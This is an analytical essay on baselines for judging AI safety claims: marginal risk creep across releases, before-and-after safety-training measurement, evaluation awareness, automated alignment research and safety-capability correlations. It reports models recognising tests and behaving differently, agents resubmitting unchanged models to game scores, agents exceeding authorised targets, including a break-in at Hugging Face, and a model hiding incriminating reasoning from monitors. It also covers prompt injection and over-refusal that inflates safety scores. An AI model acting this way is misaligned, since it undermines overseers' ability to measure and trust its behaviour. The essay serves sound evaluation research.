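Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company may be unable to avoid these risks, but the industry or governments can. Anthropic's CEO argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

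### Five acceptable releases

A post-AI baseline can also lead to the "boiling frog" problem, even when every developer measures accurately. For example, if five releases each add 3 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success and the limit for any release is 5 points, every release is within the limit, but together they add 15 points.

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over predecessor (points) | Increase since 2023 (points) |
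|---|---|---|---|
| None (2023) | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 13% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 16% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 19% | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 22% | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 25% | 3 | 15 |

Every release passes when the developer compares it with its predecessor. If the baseline is 2023 instead, the second release already exceeds the limit, and by the fifth the total increase is 15 points, three times the limit. The result is the same whether one company released all five models or five companies released one each.

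The limit of 5 points per release does not cap the total increase over many releases. Eighteen releases that each added 5 points would raise the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 100%. A developer could also get a model that adds 6 points past the limit by first releasing a version that adds 3 points and then, a few months later, the full model, which would add only 3 more.

A limit expressed as a ratio would allow larger absolute increases as the baseline rose. If each release raised the attacker's chance of success by 30% relative to the previous one, five releases would take it from 10% to 37%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises developers to state increases in absolute terms.

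Measurement error makes the build-up even harder to notice. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about the size of the Active Site biology trial, researchers would have less than a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 10% and 13%, but about a 70% chance of detecting the full rise from 10% to 25%. Five honestly run trials, each comparing a new model with the last, could easily all find no significant uplift.

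The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, calls this gradual growth "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. It objects most strongly to developers comparing one open-weight release with the previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope". Users keep copies of open-weight models, so a developer that discovers the total risk is too high can't withdraw earlier releases.

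A moving baseline doesn't have to produce this result. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under that principle, the permitted increase in the example would be zero, and even the first release would fail. The risk builds up because developers allow themselves a small increase each time. But even a limit of zero would not help if another developer ignored it, because that developer's model would become part of the existing state of the art.

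### Reporting both baselines

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish both figures. In the example, the fifth developer would report that its model adds 3 points over existing models and that the total has risen 15 points since 2023.

Alaga and Chen ask developers to at least say which baseline they use, which would itself be an improvement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Readers can't add up results measured against different baselines.

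But publishing both figures does not stop the fifth release. Anthropic's policy comes closest to this remedy because it requires reports to cover absolute risk as well as any argument about marginal risk. Anthropic has extra duties to explain that argument only once it decides that the industry-wide risk is high, and the policy gives no number for "high".

### Fixing a date

A developer could instead measure every release against the same year and keep the 5-point limit. The second release in the example would then need stronger safeguards, and the developer could not get around the rule through a series of small steps.

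The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment alone had raised the attacker's chance from 10% to 14% since 2023. A developer who simply compared today with 2023 would attribute those 4 points to AI. Anthropic's footnote avoids this problem by fixing only the AI models at 2023 and letting the rest of the world change. The developer must then estimate what attackers could do today with old models, which is easiest to test while those models are still available.

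A harder objection is that a fixed baseline date may hold one developer responsible for risk it cannot remove. Suppose a sixth company builds a model that also gives attackers a 25% chance of success. The model fails the test because it raises that chance by 15 percentage points relative to 2023, but attackers will still have a 25% chance if the company withholds it. The Forum adds that a strict fixed standard could put developers who follow it at a disadvantage if others don't, and that they may be unable to keep following it without industry-wide or international rules.

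This is a good objection to a rule that would force the sixth company to withhold its model, but a much weaker one to a rule that requires strong safeguards when the company releases it. The company can follow the second rule by itself, and doing so protects its users and stops attackers who would not have switched to another model.

Every company can also use this excuse at the same time. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. The analogy is imperfect because the mine owners had all exposed the worker, whereas the sixth company has not yet released anything. But it shows why "it would have happened anyway" can be a poor defence even when it is true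 of every company.

A sensible compromise would be to use the fixed-date baseline to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, and the post-AI baseline to decide whether withholding the model altogether would achieve anything.

### Capping the total

A cap on the combined risk from all developers would address the accumulation directly. A cap 10 points above the 2023 level would allow the first three releases in the example, which total 9 points, but not the fourth. Somebody would have to decide who may use the allowance. If it went to whoever released first, companies would have a reason to hurry, and one company could use nearly all of it before a more careful rival was ready. Giving each of five companies 2 points would avoid the rush, but would block every release in the example unless its developer improved the safeguards.

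The total is also hard to measure. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget that defines risk as expected harm over a set period and limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute. This could help a company manage its own system, but it doesn't divide a budget among competing developers. A shared cap would also have to account for attackers who combine several models, and for harms that depend on how many people use each model.

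No developer can impose a cap on the others. Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block a company from training, releasing or internally using a model if the risk was unacceptable. A regulator with that power could apply one cap to every company, which would largely answer the sixth company's complaint that its own restraint achieves nothing.

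A regulator would still have to act early. It could order companies to add safeguards to models that run on their own servers, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so it would have to apply the cap to open-weight models before release. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

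## Safety training measured before and after

Developers' safety frameworks call for safeguards, and one of the most common is training a model not to misbehave. To show that the training worked, a developer typically compares how often the model fails a set of tests before and after training. For example, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that their automated system reduced "safety failure rates" for problems such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

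The counterfactual baseline is the model's failure rate before safety training. A developer can keep a copy of that earlier model and run both versions on the same prompts on the same day. This avoids a weakness of many before-and-after comparisons, in which other conditions change between the two measurements. But the result still depends on which models and tests the developer chooses, and the model may behave differently outside the tests.

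### What goes into a failure rate

"Before" can refer to several models. Suppose an early version of a model fails 40% of tests, the version just before safety training fails 15%, the developer's previous release fails 6%, and the finished model fails 3%. The developer could report a drop of 37, 12 or 3 percentage points. Only the 12-point drop measures the effect of the safety training. The 3-point drop is what users gain by switching to the new release, and some of that gain may come from the new model being larger.

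The choice of tests matters as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. They score a method by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closes:

$$g = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $b$ is the model's score before safety training and $s$ is its score after. If the score is the share of prompts that the model handles safely, $g$ is the relative reduction in failures. It doesn't show how many failures were prevented, because a rise from 50% to 90% and a rise from 95% to 99% both cut failures by 80%.

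The best method against sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%. Chen and colleagues calculate the overall score as a geometric mean across benchmarks, which stays low if any one of them barely improves. A developer who reported only the most favourable benchmark could have claimed more than twice the improvement.

A failure rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an AI agent that reads it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a drop of 3.6 percentage points, or about 18-fold. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would work would fall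 from 98% to 19%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how much the measured improvement can depend on whether success is counted per attempt or per series of attempts.

### Tests made of past failures

Testing a model on prompts that earlier versions failed is useful because those prompts show what needs fixing, but it exaggerates improvement. The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Chance contributed to some of the original failures, so even a model that had not improved would probably pass some of those prompts on a retest.

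Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts. The model fails each of 100 hard prompts 60% of the time and each of 900 easy ones 5% of the time, so on the first run it fails about 60 hard prompts and 45 easy ones. The developer keeps those 105 prompts as her test set, so the model's failure rate on it starts at 100%. If she runs the same model on the set again, it will fail about 36 of the hard prompts and two of the easy ones. The failure rate falls to about 36% even though the model hasn't changed.

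Some developers set their models to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a second run would reproduce all 105 failures. But the problem returns when anything alters the model. Even training it on cookery recipes would make some borderline unsafe answers safe and some borderline safe answers unsafe. Because the test set contains only prompts that the model failed, the developer would see only the changes from unsafe to safe.

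Choosing a model because it scores badly can have the same effect. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues picked the usable model with the most room to improve, which probably made some models look slightly worse at the start than they really were. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 examples, so the error would typically be a few percentage points, too little to explain most of their results.

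### Isolating the effect of the training

The developer can measure regression to the mean by running the untrained model again on the old test set. She can avoid it by using fresh prompts, collected without regard to whether any model fails them. She can also give a copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training, on data unrelated to the misbehaviour, to see what any further training would have done.

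In the invented example, suppose that ordinary training cuts the model's failure rate on every prompt by a tenth, and safety training cuts it by half:

| Model | Failures on the 105 old prompts | Failures on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, first run | 100% | 10.5% |
| Untrained, second run | 36% | 10.5% |
| After ordinary training | 33% | 9.5% |
| After safety training | 18% | 5.3% |

On fresh prompts, failures fall by 50%, or by 44% relative to ordinary training. A developer who compared the 18% failure rate with 100% would claim an 82% reduction.

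Chen and colleagues' experiments show that safety gains on one benchmark can largely disappear on fresh tests. In one experiment, the AI agents tried to improve a model's score on a single prompt injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, which they had not optimised for, and it made the model worse on a third. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks (jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the gains again mostly failed to carry over.

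The researchers also restricted which training methods the agents could use against sycophancy and gave each method the same computing budget. Plain training on public datasets closed 6% of the gap, compared with 26% when the agents could use any method. The plain training is the closest the study comes to an arm with ordinary training. However, the agents chose the datasets to reduce sycophancy, so unrelated data would probably have done less. Each figure comes from a single run.

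Another check is whether the trained model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything will pass most safety tests. In the jailbreak experiment, comparing failure rates alone would have favoured the less useful models, because methods that made the model refuse too much closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, while methods that passed a check on refusals closed 29%.

### When the model recognises the test

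Even fresh tests can mislead if the model detects it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a particular problem when measuring the effect of training against covert misbehaviour, the subject of a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. After such training, a model might fail fewer tests because it misbehaves less or because it has become better at detecting tests.

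Let $a$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $r$ its failure rate on those tests, and $u$ its failure rate on the others. The measured rate is

$$M = a\,r + (1-a)\,u$$

Suppose a model fails 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of tests before training, the measured failure rate is 16%. If it recognises 80% afterwards, the measured rate is 4%, even though the model behaves no better when it thinks the situation is real. If training also halved the failure rate on unrecognised tests to 10%, the measured rate would fall eightfold to 2%, while misbehaviour outside tests would only halve.

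Researchers have tried to estimate the size of this effect by suppressing the internal signals that accompany test recognition. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Results on other tests changed little. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar pattern but says questions about causality remain. Suppressing one signal may disturb others, so misbehaviour could rise for reasons other than reduced test recognition.

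Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested this method on a model whose behaviour they knew because they had trained it to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it write code in tests as it would in ordinary use. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a harmless habit that researchers planted may be easier to uncover than misbehaviour that a model learned by itself.

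Telling a model that it is talking to real users doesn't fully convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. As the title suggests, a model that suspects a test might also act out the misbehaviour that researchers seem to expect, which could make the measured rate of misbehaviour too high rather than too low.

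A different approach is to make the tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two techniques for making tests more realistic. In the first, an AI simulator drafts several versions of each step in a test, then revises them using advice from a copy of the tested model on how to make them more realistic. The second runs coding tests inside software like that used by a deployed agent. Combining the two made tests more realistic than either did alone.

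It is hard to tell whether such changes succeed, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it studied almost never voiced awareness, and warns that monitoring their outputs would miss any awareness that affected their behaviour. Measures can also disagree. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model voiced awareness more often than its recent predecessors, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

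Researchers can therefore show that awareness affects some measured failure rates, but they can't yet subtract its effect with any precision. When Chen and colleagues trained larger models against ten failures at once, they rejected any method that significantly increased signs of awareness over the untrained model. This is a useful safeguard, but their awareness rating depends largely on what the model says, so a method that increased only awareness the model doesn't express could pass.

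### Automated researchers against ten failures

In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, each AI researcher was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. It read earlier research, proposed a method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

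To guard against overfitting, the researchers told the agents which benchmarks to improve but never showed them the test questions. The researchers also kept a further benchmark entirely hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. They also used this hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another. They selected nothing based on the Petri results, so those results don't have the same selection bias.

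Petri confirmed an improvement for almost every failure, though not always as large as on the benchmarks. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. In three-turn Petri conversations, the average misbehaviour score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7 on a scale where 1 is best, only 28% of the way to a perfect score. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way. The Petri scale doesn't measure failure rates, so the percentages are only loosely comparable, but the deception result suggests that the benchmarks overstated the improvement.

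The claim that the methods preserved other abilities also needs qualification. The researchers rejected a method only if it significantly reduced a model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The instruction-following test could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. If the training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The comparisons weren't fully independent, because some shared an untrained model, but a real loss of ability is still more likely than not.

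The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. One resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported result.

The study's methods may not work as well where no good benchmark exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then believe they had made a model safe when they had not. The version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), has a bolder title than the paper, and the paper's phrase "well-characterized" describes the evidence better.

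### Why the human comparison is not a contest

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people, collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. They each submitted a written plan, which the study's team carried out, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts for each failure. Picking the best of so many attempts also inflates the winning score, just as picking the most favorable of several baselines inflates an effect. If random errors had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and all 150 methods were equally good,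 the bias would be about 8 points. It is probably smaller here because the methods were not equally good.

For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on other abilities and scored above zero, so the human baseline was very low. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

The result also depends on which humans serve as the baseline. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, more than four times the 20% average for six researchers' ideas. But it also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

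The agents' winning method for reducing deception used the same central idea as the best human proposal, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from refining an idea rather than having a better one. Chen and colleagues found further evidence for this when they started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores.

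A fair comparison would let people run experiments too, with either the same number of attempts or the same budget as the agents. An equal budget would buy far more agent time than human time, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. The study supports this suggestion better than the claim that agents are better researchers.

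### New models on new tests

Companies often change their tests when they release a new model, because the old tests have become too easy or new problems have appeared. A score from last year's system card is then a poor baseline. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns against comparing its results directly with those in earlier cards, and reruns some older models on the current tests. It uses the latest versions of those models, so their scores may differ from those published at launch.

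Running the predecessor again removes differences between tests, but not the bias in how the company chose the prompts. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It cautions that error rates on these conversations don't represent ordinary use, but the selection also affects the comparison between models. If two equally safe models each fail 10% of all prompts, but different ones, the newer model will look far safer on a test made from the older model's failures.

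The same problem affects OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacking models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models, which OpenAI says it expected to do worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This guards against Astra having learned that attacker's style, but the prompts were still tailored to its predecessors. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test, which is better evidence because the attackers adapt to each model's answers. OpenAI had kept those attackers out of Astra's training too.

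OpenAI also built a new test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. The difference is large, but zero failures in 50 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and a test modelled on a known incident can't show how a model will behave in an unfamiliar one. In a later update to the card, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

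Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with other models on some tests and with a fixed standard on others. On its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and describes it as the company's most aligned model to date. On an updated test of running online influence campaigns, the card reports that a version of Opus 5 trained only to be helpful fell well short of the ability needed to run one autonomously. Using a fixed standard doesn't require scores from older models, but it can't show whether the new model is safer than the last one.

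Comparing models on realistic work avoids some of these problems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The simulation is probably closer to real use than prompts chosen to be difficult.

But flags count only the misbehaviour that a monitor detects, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 cases. If Astra received 40 flags and the monitor still caught 80% of cases, misbehaviour would have halved. If the monitor now caught only 50%, Astra would have misbehaved 80 times, a fall of a fifth. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, so detection may be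 unlikely to fall that far in ordinary work. OpenAI could find out by having people check a random sample of unflagged tasks from both models.

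## Safety progress compared with scaling and simpler methods

Comparing a model with a copy from before its safety training shows what the training changed. A developer who claims progress in safety usually also means that the work achieved something that would not otherwise have happened. But a more capable model might have passed the same tests without the training, or a simpler method, such as adding a sentence to the prompt, might have worked just as well.

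### Measuring the link with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. Their title is their word for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale and gave each model a single capability score:

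$$C_i = \sum_j v_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on test $j$, and the weights $v_j$ spread the models' scores out as far as possible. This one score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

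| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| DiscrimEval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
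| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Scores on about half of the study's benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A model can do well on ETHICS by knowing which actions people consider wrong, whereas its scores on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test depend on how it behaves. WMDP scores correlate negatively with capability almost by definition, because correct answers about dangerous subjects count as unsafe.

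The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, while another, calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. If a model is always confident to degree $c$ and is right with probability $p$, its Brier score (lower is better) is essentially

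$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only one term of the Brier score measures calibration, so a model can have a better (lower) score and still be worse calibrated. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. One that is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.10, even though it is too cautious. A developer who compared these two models by Brier score would mistake higher accuracy for better calibration. The score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating a single model.

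A correlation describes a benchmark, not a particular model. To judge one release, a developer could fit a line relating earlier models' safety scores to their capability scores and see how far the new model lies above it. If safety scores have risen by 4 points for every point of capability, we would expect a model 3 capability points ahead of its predecessor to score 12 points higher on safety. If it scores 14 points higher, only the extra 2 points could be attributed to safety work. On a benchmark where more capable models usually do worse, such as one for sycophancy, even an unchanged score could be progress.

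The line is an imperfect counterfactual because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. The line would then include the benefits of earlier safety work, and comparisons with it would understate the effect of new work. Ren and colleagues partly checked for this using base models, which developers have not yet trained to be helpful chatbots. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 0.70, so capability probably explains most of the pattern on that benchmark.

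### Newer models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. More capable models tended to do better at simulated customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Adding 19 models weakened the second correlation to −0.16. A similar expansion raised the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks from 0.08 to 0.34, but either change could be due to chance.

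These results give little reason to expect more capable models to blackmail less without targeted work, or to reliably blackmail more. Such correlations can also be unstable. On one measure of how well models recognise harmless behaviour, the correlation with a knowledge test fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. Ren and colleagues' correlations come from 26 chat models, so the moderate ones may also be unreliable.

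Models of similar capability can differ a lot in safety. Mistral-Large and Amazon's Nova-Lite scored 44% and 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful tasks, Mistral-Large's safety score was 0.24 and Nova-Lite's was 0.76. Developers' choices could therefore have a large effect on safety.

AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the group, got the highest score, 0.89, which may partly reflect incompetence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an extreme example in which GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 is capable enough to help design weapons.

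Some evidence suggests that targeted safety work adds to what scaling achieves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that fine-tuning for safety made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from general gains in capability.

### When capability causes the gain

A gain in safety is still a gain if greater capability caused it. Someone who gets a true answer instead of a false one is better off whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. But a new model being more truthful than the old one doesn't show that the developer's safety research made it so. The improvement might have happened without that research, in which case the research would not be "additional", as the term is used for carbon credits.

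The objection also doesn't show that total risk has fallen. Ren and colleagues point out that growth in capability makes models more truthful but also gives them more knowledge that people could use to build weapons. A developer who reported only the gain in truthfulness could be accurate and still mislead readers about the risk.

Ren and colleagues also argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. This is sensible advice, but a method can also help by reducing a harm sooner than a larger model would. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to 1,000 people a year and its successor will halve that number anyway, a training method that halves it a year earlier spares 500 people. The developer can fairly claim credit for those 500, but not for people spared after the successor would have arrived.

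They also recommend designing safety benchmarks that have a low correlation with capability, and publishing that correlation. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero.

### Very cheap alternatives

The cheapest alternative to a safety method is a rule that ignores its input. Wang and colleagues tried one on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a proportion $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a rule that always answers "unsafe" gets

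$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a rule that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A developer could therefore raise such a model's score to 0.69 by making it call everything unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the rule only 0.5, the same as guessing.

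Adding an instruction to the prompt also takes almost no effort. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that such instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10% on several benchmarks, an improvement that is not hard for a training method to exceed. But prompting is a much stronger baseline when the aim is to control what a model writes about.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

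A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $x$ is the original list, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. The hope is that each feature corresponds to a concept that people understand, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could then detect the concept by checking whether its feature is active, or steer the model by turning the feature up or down.

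*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this tool with simpler methods on two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of labelled texts. Another, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. An AI judge rated steering by whether the answer was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept.

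| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

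Prompting scored more than five times as high as sparse autoencoders at steering. In detection, most of the gap between the probe and the basic sparse autoencoder came from unequal data. The probe learned from 144 labelled texts for each concept, while the autoencoder relied on feature labels written by another AI system. The autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose the feature for each concept. Counting words did about as well, which suggests that the detection task was fairly easy.

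In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested what sparse autoencoders would add for someone who already had simpler methods. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they tried five standard methods with ten settings each, picked the best on one set of examples and tested it on another. They then repeated the process with probes based on sparse autoencoders as an extra option.

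With plenty of data, the new option was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. It did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. It also did no better than a simple classifier when some training examples had wrong labels or the test texts differed from the training texts. A method can therefore look best on some datasets without improving overall performance.

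### The defenders' reply

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench treated sparse autoencoders unfairly because many features had poor labels. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features using the tags that people add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With the new labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting.

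This is good evidence that the old labels limited the tool's performance, but weaker evidence that the tool matches LoRA. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the new labels were simpler topics such as baseball, and prompting also did better on those. The researchers also kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. A developer usually starts with a concept to control and can't switch to another just because it matches a feature better.

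Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow prompts. This matters little to a developer who wants to control a product, because the model is already trained and the prompt works, but it matters more to researchers who want to understand the model. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in products, but turning up a feature and watching what the model writes directly tests whether the feature's label is right.

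Sparse autoencoders might also find concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. I find this the most convincing argument for them, but we still need to compare what they find with what researchers would have discovered without them, for instance by reading the model's answers. Kantamneni and colleagues tried some such uses, including finding errors in datasets. Sparse autoencoders looked promising at first, but improved versions of the simple methods gave similar results. The researchers don't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

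### Giving the rival method a fair chance

Researchers have more reason to improve their own method than the one they hope to beat. Most methods have settings, such as how fast a model learns during training or how strongly to amplify a feature, and choosing them well can greatly improve the results.

Suppose two equally good methods each average 70 across all settings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a team tries 20 settings of its own method and one of the old method, it can expect a best score of about 75.6 for its own and 70 for the old one. This 5.6-point difference shouldn't be credited to the new method, because it comes entirely from tuning that could have improved the old method too. Testing on fresh data won't reveal the problem, because the better settings really are better.

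A fair comparison gives both methods the same data, tuning and compute. AxBench's detection results show how much equal data can matter. Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for each method and choosing among them without looking at the test results. A similar number can be hard to define, because a prompt can be worded in countless ways while another method may have only one or two settings. Researchers should therefore also report how many options they tried for each method.

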